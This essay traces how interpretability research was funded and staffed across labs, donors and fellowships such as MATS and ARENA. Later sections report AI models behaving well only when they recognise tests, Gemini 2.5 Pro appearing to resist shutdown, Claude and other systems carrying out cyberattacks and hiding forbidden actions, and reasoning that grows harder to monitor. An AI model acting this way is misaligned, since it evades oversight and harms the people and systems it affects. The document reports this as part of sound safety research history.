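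Some people still doubted the field in 2025. In August, Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were accustomed to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal" (Potts, 2025). He was preparing for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organised for academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. Both companies were already committed to the subject while its researchers still felt they had to defend it, which suggests that companies did not wait for general scientific approval.

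### Doubt on the forums

The forums also gave people reasons to doubt interpretability. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, rejected most of the ways it was supposed to reduce AI risk in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023). His main objection was that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. For example, he thought it would be easier to catch a deceptive model by testing its behaviour or reading the reasoning it writes out in English.

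Segerie was particularly doubtful about plans to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system, or just to one that can recognise guns. Abilities such as hacking depend on many features working together, and none of them has to look suspicious on its own. He also cited another critic, Stephen Casper, to argue that practitioners hardly used interpretability tools. Nobody had publicly reported using one in a leading product such as ChatGPT. If companies paid for this research because customers disliked black boxes, they had little to show those customers in 2023.

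Segerie found recruitment the most convincing benefit of interpretability. He called the field a "honeypot" for technically skilled newcomers, but thought it attracted too many of them. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research, a safety organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its other hackathons. These numbers are the clearest evidence that people entering AI safety found interpretability credible.

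In the replies to Segerie, the organiser of ARENA's most recent course disputed what the projects meant. The organiser said they were mainly supposed to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work on it. By the end, some participants thought more highly of the subject and others less. The organiser had since joined Nanda's group at MATS, so was not a neutral source. But on this account, the newcomers followed researchers they had met, and the arguments on the forums may have mattered less.

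Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the most popular reply to Segerie's post. He objected to judging new science by uses people could already imagine, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone understood it. He thought interpretability was the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. A researcher at Google DeepMind described the company's interpretability work as a bet that it would make new alignment techniques possible.

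Segerie later stood by the post's priorities but had come to think that interpretability was more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related techniques for steering models through their internal activity. Like Christiano, he became more optimistic after seeing results, and Anthropic had produced some of the best-known results.

Segerie had complained that interpretability was not useful enough. More recently, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has worried that researchers will pursue usefulness and stop trying to understand the models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* attacks the idea that the field should give up its ambition of full understanding and measure progress by practical results.

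### Did any of this reach company managers?

The forums cannot have persuaded the first companies to fund interpretability. Google was paying for Olah's research years before Hubinger's post, and OpenAI had already given him a team. The forums could have influenced later decisions, including whether to keep funding the field.

In his description of the field in 2023, Segerie wrote that Redwood Research and Conjecture, an AI safety startup, had partly moved away from interpretability. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had active new teams and Anthropic still had its own. If the big labs had been following opinion in the safety community, they might have lost some enthusiasm too. This is weak evidence that they weren't following it, because they had far more money than Redwood and Conjecture and could afford to keep several lines of research going.

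Segerie also suspected that some safety research at the big labs served to make their work on more powerful AI look legitimate. If so, managers might have funded interpretability partly because forum readers, including people they hoped to hire, admired it. The forums would then have affected company budgets without changing managers' views of the science. But Segerie presented the suspicion as an impression and gave no example of a manager who reasoned this way.

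Nanda's career is the most promising case of forum influence on a company. He worked with Olah at Anthropic, became known to newcomers through his guide, and then joined Google DeepMind. If DeepMind hired him for his following, the forums helped shape a large company's interpretability work, but if it hired him for what he had learned at Anthropic, then Anthropic deserves most of the credit.

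## Did fellowships train the people whom companies hired?

Safety donors may have influenced the labs by supplying their staff, even if the labs' managers never read forum posts about safety. These donors spend heavily on training and recruitment. One team at Coefficient Giving funds fellowships, courses, student groups and events, mostly to bring people into work on AI risk. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about as much as the organisation reported spending on all its technical safety research that year.

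### From a course to a job

In the usual account, a newcomer takes a short course, joins a fellowship under an experienced researcher, and publishes a first paper there. The newcomer then applies for jobs with that paper and a reference from the researcher.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is one such course. ARENA (2026) describes its January and February 2026 round in London, which had about 370 applicants and 29 participants. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spent a week each on mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good behaviour) and ways of testing language models. They finished with a week on their own projects. In the interpretability week, they reproduced results from well-known papers on topics including induction heads and sparse autoencoders. The guest speakers that week were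 Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

MATS, the largest fellowship, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in the summer of 2025 (MATS 2025). A year later, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers (MATS 2026). Many fellows study interpretability, and in one cohort 52 per cent of the fellows' presentations featured it.

Nanda selects his own MATS fellows, and *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes how this worked in 2025. Applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a report. The best 32 or so joined a five-week online programme, which ended with two weeks of research in pairs. He then chose about eight participants, mostly on the quality of that research, for 12 weeks in Berkeley. Each pair there wrote a paper and met him for an hour and a half a week. He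 says all his recent fellows have published their papers at a leading machine learning conference.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said that employers want a finished piece of research and references from people they trust. He said that getting through MATS's selection also counts in a candidate's favour. So a fellowship provides evidence about a person as well as training, and this evidence would help a lab choose whom to hire even if the fellow had learned nothing.

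Few people seem to go through every step in order. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Only seven people had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. This is probably an undercount, since people are less likely to list a junior course once they have something more impressive. Still, about 85 per cent of the MATS profiles showed no earlier fellowship.

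Redwood Research also trained newcomers through REMIX, a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp it ran in the winter of 2022–23, after an earlier and more general bootcamp called MLAB. Gabriel Wu, then a Harvard student, went from REMIX to an internship at Redwood and later joined OpenAI's alignment staff. He gives much of the credit to the students in Harvard's AI safety group, who kept pushing him to apply for things. Redwood's teaching outlasted its bootcamps because ARENA based its course on MLAB, according to *ARENA*, a web page by someone who worked through the material.

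### Who pays for the training

Donors pay most of the visible costs. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant to ARENA of about $318,000 in July 2024, after earlier support in November 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records the next grant as £817,200, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists it as £845,790, or about $1.04 million, after a later increase. If the increased grant covered only three rounds of about 30 people, it came to roughly $11,500 a person.

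MATS costs more because its fellows stay longer and do research. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and up to $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the stipend and computing alone could come to about $30,000. Some fellows stay on for several months to finish their papers. MATS reported that the 36 who did so in 2024 generally had grants from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another safety donor.

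Mentors may contribute the most to fellows' training, and donors don't pay for them. MATS does not pay its mentors, many of whom work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When MATS surveyed former fellows in 2024, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. Only their peers scored higher, at 82 per cent. A DeepMind researcher who trains a fellow passes on skills developed largely at a lab's expense, while a donor pays the fellow's rent. Labs and donors therefore both pay for the same person's training, which doesn't obviously fit either the seeding argument or the lab-led account.

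### What the programmes know about their alumni

The 2024 survey covered the first four MATS cohorts, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46 per cent of those cohorts. Of these, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment: 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent as independent researchers. The results do not show how many of the employers were companies.

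ARENA surveys its participants at an earlier stage. On the last day of the 2026 round, four of the 29 were in the middle of applying for particular safety jobs, and 24 more were applying or planning to. They rated their confidence in mechanistic interpretability at 7.0 out of 10, up from 3.7 before the course. They felt they had learned a lot in a week, but a lab might judge their skills differently. ARENA's (2025) advertisement for the course listed alumni who had become MATS fellows or engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. None of these is a company that trains leading models, although at least one former participant now works at Google DeepMind.

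Clay's figures are useful because they come from outside the programmes. Clay estimates that about 80 per cent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, but produced the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and calls it directional. The LinkedIn profiles behind it cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship on theirs. If the pattern is even roughly right, the fellowships have mainly staffed AI safety nonprofits, and companies have hired a minority of the alumni.

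MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. The selection analysis treats the responses as an upper bound on what the programme achieved because successful alumni are more likely to answer, as MATS openly acknowledges.

Open Philanthropy asked more broadly what had influenced people's careers. Its 2020 and 2023 surveys covered people who were working on large-scale risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs. The 329 respondents in 2023 each named their four most important influences without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named something that the team running the survey was funding. University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent.

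Far fewer people named fellowships. Six named MATS, and seven named REMIX or MLAB. This is partly because the 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. But the low counts also suggest that, for people who entered the field in those years, the important step was often deciding to work on AI risk, which they did before anyone taught them interpretability.

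The funder has cautioned that it found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The survey also covered every kind of work on large-scale risks, so it can't show what drew people to interpretability.

None of these surveys had a control group. They covered people who took part in a programme or already worked in the field, but not similar people who did neither, so they can't show how many alumni would have ended up in the same jobs without help.

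### Neel Nanda's route

Nanda's career shows how hard it is to divide the credit, even when the facts are fairly clear. He read LessWrong as a teenager and got to know effective altruists while studying mathematics at Cambridge. He expected to go into finance, but a careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out what safety research was like before deciding. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on internships, including one at DeepMind.

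None of this led him to interpretability. He didn't much like any of his internship projects, and he found the subject only when Anthropic hired him to work under Chris Olah. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he says he "massively lucked out" in getting the job. He also says that enjoying the work and being good at it mattered more to his decisions than exactly how large he thought the risk from AI was.

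By the time of that interview he had left Anthropic and was living on grants, of which Open Philanthropy's may have been only one. One of his main projects in this period was to reverse engineer a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 11 + 5 makes 4 because the count starts again after 12. The network treated each number as a turn around a circle, so that 3 is a quarter turn and 6 is a half turn, and added two numbers by combining their turns. The count starts again automatically because a full turn ends where it began. He had expected the network to add the numbers and then subtract 12 if the answer was too large, as a person would.

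The network did this with trigonometry. If *a* and *b* are the angles for the two numbers, it can find the cosine of their sum from the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, which needs only multiplication and subtraction, both easy for a network. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers recovering a complete algorithm that nobody had programmed. A person with a small grant could do the research because the network was small enough to study without a lab's computers.

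Google DeepMind then hired Nanda, who now runs its mechanistic interpretability team. In 2025 he wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading labs. One of them, Arthur Conmy, led DeepMind's applied interpretability team under him.

Nanda's career supports both the seeding argument and the lab-led account. Without the safety community, he would probably have gone into finance, and donors later paid for his independent research and for the fellows he trained. But he learned interpretability from Olah at Anthropic, on an Anthropic salary, and has taught it while working for Google. He seems to have got his motive from the safety community and his skill from a lab. His case is better evidence that the safety community brought people into the field than that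 its grants did, because he was already an interpretability researcher when the grants came.

### Who had the idea of sparse autoencoders?

Ideas also moved between labs and grant-funded researchers. Sparse autoencoders are a good example because three groups published on them within ten months.

The problem was the one Olah had described for Open Philanthropy in 2021, that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at some point, *x*, and turns it into a longer list, *f*, in which each entry stands for one possible feature. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. During training, the researchers adjust it to make this quantity as small as possible:

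(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (sum of the entries in *f*)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each piece of activity with a few features, which often have a single meaning that a person can recognise.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* made the problem precise in September 2022 and suggested this family of methods as one possible solution. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the startup Conjecture posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the method should find, and showed that a very simple autoencoder could recover them. Their results on a real language model were incomplete, but they published early so that other people could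 start using the method.

Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS fellow, extended this work with Sharkey and three others. In September 2023 they reported that sparse autoencoders found features in small language models that were easier to interpret than those found by other methods. About three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which a much larger team split the 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. One feature responded to DNA sequences and another to legal language.

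| Work | Date | Authors | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | Anthropic, with a Harvard contributor | Mainly Anthropic |
| Conjecture's interim report | December 2022 | Three Conjecture researchers | Conjecture, a company with outside investors |
| Cunningham and colleagues' paper | September 2023 | Five researchers, most of them outside any company | MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy supported three of the authors; companies donated computing |
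| *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | A team of more than 20 at Anthropic | Anthropic |

The paper with the most philanthropic support came out three weeks before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. A study that large takes longer than three weeks to design and run, so Anthropic's researchers must have been well into their own work by then. They could have learned something from Conjecture's report and from the early results that Cunningham's group posted online. Conjecture's researchers had in turn started from Anthropic's account of the problem. The general technique is older than any of this work. In 2021, academics at Berkeley, working with Yann LeCun of Facebook, used a related method on a language model, with no apparent involvement from safety donors.

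Philanthropy therefore can't be credited with giving Anthropic the idea. But a few people on modest grants kept pace with one of the best-funded interpretability teams in the world, and their independent result made Anthropic's more believable. A company deciding whether to spend more on the method would have had good reason to care about that. Cunningham also later joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

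### The names on two papers

The author lists on the labs' papers give a rough indication of how many lab researchers came through these programmes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces how a version of Claude plans rhymes and does arithmetic, has 27 authors. At least two have a clear connection to grant-funded training. Cunningham was a MATS fellow, and McDougall developed ARENA's course before moving to the labs.

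Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers to use, has ten authors. At least two of them also qualify, Conmy as a former MATS fellow and Nanda as a former grant holder. That brings the total to at least four of 37 authors, or 11 per cent.

This count is a minimum because it includes only people whose connections are well documented. Searching every author's history would probably raise it. Long author lists also include engineers who built the software and would not have needed a safety fellowship. The sample is also tiny. One more name at DeepMind would move its share by ten percentage points, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between the two companies.

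Still, the four hold or have held influential positions. Nanda runs DeepMind's team, Conmy leads part of it, and McDougall helped train many of the people who might join it. A count of staff could therefore understate any effect the programmes had on the labs' research.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as MATS, EleutherAI, FAR AI and several universities. Six of them were at Apollo Research, whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that the organization would not exist without MATS. In that case a fellowship helped create an employer of interpretability researchers, which is easier to credit to philanthropy than a job at a lab that was hiring anyway.

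### Would the labs have hired them anyway?

Fellowships may select people whom employers would want in any case. MATS now makes offers to about one applicant in 18, so anyone who gets in would probably have done well elsewhere. A high rate of later employment may therefore reflect the admissions process more than the training.

Nanda says Conmy already had several great interpretability papers when he became a MATS fellow, though Conmy says he still gained a fair amount from the fellowship. He had earlier helped Redwood Research explain how a language model works out which name should complete a sentence. DeepMind might well have hired him without MATS, but much of his record came from Redwood, which also depended on safety donors, so philanthropy would still have contributed to his training.

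The 2024 survey also suggests that many fellows were already committed, since 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. They would probably have kept looking for a way into the field. The survey's most impressive result about influence is that 78 per cent of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But this figure combines two quite different answers, and "possibly" is only weak evidence that MATS made the difference.

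The programmes can reasonably reply that they make careers happen sooner. Kidd says MATS aims more to speed up people already interested in the field than to convert new ones. He thinks that without it, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. On average, ARENA's participants guessed that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks, compared with one week on the course. In the MATS survey, 14 per cent of alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent said more than six. These are guesses by people who liked the programmes, but they are modest, and a few months can matter in a field this young.

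Fellowships could have a larger effect on people new to interpretability. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before. Some would surely have found good jobs in AI anyway, but it is much less clear that they would have become interpretability researchers. A company that wants to double its interpretability team needs such people, even if it thought of the team long before.

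MATS could learn much more from the data it already has. It scores its applicants, so it could compare how many of those it only just accepted and only just rejected were working at a lab 18 months later. The two groups should be similar at the start, because the scores are a poor guide to ability. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, though those figures cover only people who got in, which makes any score look less informative. Neither MATS nor ARENA has published such a comparison. It would also be weak evidence about the most talented fellows, who were never close to the cut-off and may account for much of a programme's influence.

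Even a clear result would not show what the labs would have done without the fellowships. If a fellowship got someone a job at Anthropic ahead of a candidate who was nearly as good, it changed who was hired but did little for the field. Kidd says this is not usually the case, because employers tell him they have the money and the need but can't find enough candidates who meet their standard. That is plausible for a specialised subject, but Kidd runs a programme that supplies candidates. The hiring managers could settle the question by saying whom they would have hired instead, or whether they would have left the post empty.

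## Why did the labs pay for interpretability?

Labs have to fund interpretability jobs before they can hire for them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all paying for interpretability before MATS and ARENA had many alumni. The lab-led account is strongest if the companies did this for their own reasons, without any influence from donors.

A lab could have had any of four motives. Its leaders may have believed that powerful AI is dangerous and that looking inside models would make it safer. They may have expected interpretability to give them better models, or models that are easier to control. They may have wanted to attract researchers and look responsible. Or customers and regulators may have been asking for explanations of what the models do.

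How much the safety movement could have influenced the labs depends on which of these motives they had. Leaders who acted on a belief about AI risk may have got it from the movement, which is an obvious possible source for several of Anthropic's founders. The movement also has some influence if a lab funds interpretability to recruit people who care about AI risk. But a company that wants fewer faults in its models, or more banks as customers, has a reason to fund interpretability without the movement.

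| Motive | What one would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Leaders' belief in the safety case | The lab starts the work before it has anything to sell, and the work follows the believers when they change jobs |
| Better or more controllable products | Spending rises when the research improves products, and the lab keeps the most useful results to itself |
| Recruitment and reputation | Spending follows what applicants and the public admire, whether or not anyone uses the tools |
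| Customers and regulators | Spending rises after contracts or laws that require explanations |

The best evidence would be budget documents recording what managers expected when they approved a team, but labs rarely publish those. That leaves timing and public statements, and labs write the statements partly to impress recruits, customers and governments.

### Amodei's essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly safety reasons in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Like Olah, he worries about models that deceive their testers, and he compares testing a model's behaviour for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and what weaknesses let users trick it into giving dangerous answers.

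Amodei's history of the field mentions researchers and companies but no funders. He credits Chris Olah with being unusual in trying to understand everything a network does, first at Google and then at OpenAI. When he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic with their colleagues, they decided to make interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and to apply it to language models. Amodei says Anthropic arrived at sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", whom he doesn't name. He admits that having worked at all three companies colours his view.

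Amodei's omission of these funders is only weak evidence against the seeding argument. He doesn't mention Anthropic's own early investors either, and he had little reason to list funders in a short history of a science. His account of the founding fits the belief motive well, because Anthropic had no product in 2021 and its leaders chose interpretability before any customer could have asked for it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* sets out the wider belief, calling for serious preparation for transformative AI while allowing that the whole picture may be "completely wrongheaded".

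Amodei also makes a commercial argument. Businesses avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, as in some financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can fully limit how a model behaves. In some cases the law is an obstacle, since lenders, for example, must be able to explain their mortgage decisions and can't do that with a model nobody understands. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and Amodei told any competitor who disliked this to invest more in interpretability.

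This plan was announced about four years after Anthropic started the research, so it can't explain why the company began. It was also partly meant to goad Google DeepMind and OpenAI into spending more. If Anthropic had wanted interpretability mainly as a commercial advantage, it would have been odd to urge its rivals to catch up and to publish so many of its methods.

Regulators seem to have mattered even less. Amodei thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The mortgage rules gave Anthropic reason to hope for new customers, but did not require it to study its models' internals.

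In the essay, Amodei set 2027 as Anthropic's target for when "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He bet that a true "MRI" of AI models would be possible within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too slow, because AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean it had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

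The essay was written partly to recruit. It advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and encourages neuroscientists to switch fields. But the team was already growing. In April 2024 it wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), the site where it publishes its research, that it was still hiring and expected to grow substantially into 2025. The essay therefore explains a commitment Anthropic had already made.

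Amodei also complained that interpretability met "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He was troubled by reports that a machine learning conference had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for what seemed to be pretexts. His defense of the field against academics suggests that company leaders were not waiting for academia to make it respectable.

### How the other teams began

OpenAI built its first interpretability team around Olah's plan, and much of the programme moved with him to Anthropic. OpenAI still published the research on CLIP's neurons in 2021, but its next well-known interpretability project, an attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons, didn't appear until 2023. If OpenAI had seen the research as vital to its products, it would probably have rebuilt the team faster, though experienced people were scarce.

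OpenAI's next push also came from people worried about powerful AI. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, started a group called Superalignment to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. The group's plan included using AI to automate interpretability. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the group.

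OpenAI continued its interpretability research after this second loss. In November 2025 its researchers published a study of small language models trained with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each circuit had few connections and was easier to trace. The belief motive explains how the work started better than it explains why OpenAI kept paying for it after its strongest advocates had left. Some managers must have wanted it for another reason, or shared the belief without being as well known for it.

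Google DeepMind's team is harder to trace to one person. Neel Nanda is its best-known member, but DeepMind can't have entered the field by hiring him, because its researchers were doing this kind of work before he joined. In January 2023, several of them released Tracr, a tool that translates a simple program into the weights of a neural network. Researchers know exactly what algorithm such a network contains, so they can use it to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. Grants were still supporting Nanda's independent research at about that time.

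DeepMind's safety researchers seem to have made much of the early case for interpretability work. In 2023, one of them described it as a bet on making new alignment techniques possible. That was the researchers' reason, but it doesn't explain why Google's executives approved the salaries. A company of Google's size can afford a small team that its safety staff believe in without expecting much from it, and Google had treated Olah in roughly this way a decade earlier.

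### DeepMind turns to practical problems

After Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity using a given number of features, and found designs that scored better. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they learned little from this work about whether the method was useful. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful.

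The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, but this was largely wrong. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing selected knowledge from models. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods worked better. The team decided that the technique didn't deserve as much investment as the field was giving it.

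By July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of completely reverse engineering models. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he instead hoped recognising 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be enough to help, provided developers also used other safety methods.

An experiment at Anthropic also influenced him. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on those that described a real user. The difference gave them a direction in the model's activity that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, the model acted more as if the situation were real and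 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described this as important work that did not come from the field's ambition of near-complete understanding. Subtracting one list of numbers from another was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

His team now starts with a safety problem and looks for a task on today's models that would test whether a method helps. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything useful. They try the easiest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down in one experiment, the team read its written reasoning and found that the behavior came from confusion between two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutting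 down took priority, the model always complied.

The team judged its research by whether it would help advanced AI turn out well, and dropped its main technique, sparse autoencoders, for failing that test. This fits a safety motive better than a reputational one, since sparse autoencoders were popular with the newcomers a lab might want to attract. However, Nanda, Engels and colleagues were writing on a forum for people who care about safety, and they might have put more weight on making Gemini reliable when making their case to Google's managers.

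### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

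One reason was that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers have to look at the models' internal activity to find it.

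Another reason was that models had already caused trouble. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" during such an incident and what had prompted its behavior. Lindsey also wanted the team to explain the causes clearly to the public.

By this point the four motives are hard to tell apart. Investigating why a model attacked somebody's computer is safety research, and it also helps the company fix a product and answer questions from customers and governments. The lab-led account now has better support than it had in 2021, because a company that has to explain its model's behaviour needs interpretability tools whatever its founders believe. But this need can only explain recent spending, since Anthropic had been paying for the research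 for more than five years when Lindsey's statement appeared.

Some of the practical research is already fairly close to ordinary engineering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tested whether single neurons could help with safety work without any extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. A company would want to know that before releasing a model, even if nobody there was worried about AI taking over. Jasmine Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so labs now pay for some of the cost of training researchers too.

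### Does interpretability help labs build better models?

Some people in the safety community suspect that the labs' real motive for funding interpretability is to build more powerful models. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) compares interpretability with the space race, which took up 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so the government had a military reason to pay for a project that inspired its scientists. Similarly, labs could use interpretability to find inefficiencies in their models and to judge whether a new design is an advance. Researchers would then be improving their employers' products while believing they were working on safety.

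Researchers used tasks based on induction heads to find what earlier language model designs lacked, and in late 2022 they published a new design called H3. Some people in AI safety feared that interpretability had helped to produce a more capable kind of model. This was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it had little potential to make AI more capable, and sharing riskier findings first with a small number of trusted people and organisations.

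In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan argued that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, because very few proposed improvements to language models last. Those that had lasted included attention, better ways of recording word order, and a few techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Because lasting improvements are so rare, a single one inspired by interpretability could matter a great deal, so a record of failures is less reassuring than it looks.

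Critics of plex's argument replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. One of them gave a simpler explanation for its popularity, which is that it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, unlike most alignment research. What a lab funds also depends on its research leaders' tastes and on whether good people happen to be available and keen. That matches OpenAI's history fairly well.

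Another participant in the debate conceded that interpretability had a commercial benefit, but thought it came mainly from teaching researchers skills they could later use to build products. This participant guessed that the direct commercial case accounted for less than half the funding of company safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. The guess rested on personal experience, so it deserves little more weight than any other informed impression.

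The reply is incomplete because managers set budgets before they see results. A lab could have paid for interpretability because it hoped for better models, even if the research never produced them. Olah's work may also have improved how engineers think about neural networks in ways nobody can measure. But his explanations were public, so competitors could learn from them as easily as his colleagues could, and a company looking for an advantage would have little reason to pay for this benefit.

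Later work weakens the reply only slightly. In 2025 Potts argued that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones researchers can use to improve models directly, and he rejected the idea that the field is merely about analysis. Such uses give companies a reason to take an interest, and they go back at least to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to fix a network's design. But they don't show that interpretability accounts for a large part of a leading model's ability. Amodei didn't mention any such success when he was trying to persuade other companies to invest, though it would have been his best argument.

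DeepMind's results support the same conclusion, since its most elaborate technique often performed worse than simple ones. Since 2024, labs have begun using models' internals to test the models and to find the causes of bad behaviour. The case that interpretability makes products easier to control is therefore much stronger than the case that it makes them more capable.

### Did a grant or an outside result change a lab's mind?

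No public record shows a lab starting or enlarging an interpretability team because of something a grant had paid for, though two cases come close.

One link between philanthropic grants and a lab's case for funding interpretability involves Sam Marks. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for his postdoctoral post in David Bau's group at Northeastern. He then joined Anthropic and was the first author of a study in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the experiment as evidence that interpretability can be useful in practice in his essay arguing for more spending on it.

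This evidence doesn't show that the grant influenced a decision to fund interpretability. Amodei says Anthropic has been committed to interpretability since its founding, two years before the grant, and doesn't say that the experiment affected the budget. Marks did the experiment as an Anthropic employee, and its design closely resembles the auditing game that Olah's team had played at OpenAI by 2019. The grant may have helped Anthropic hire a good researcher, which is the same kind of influence that the fellowships had.

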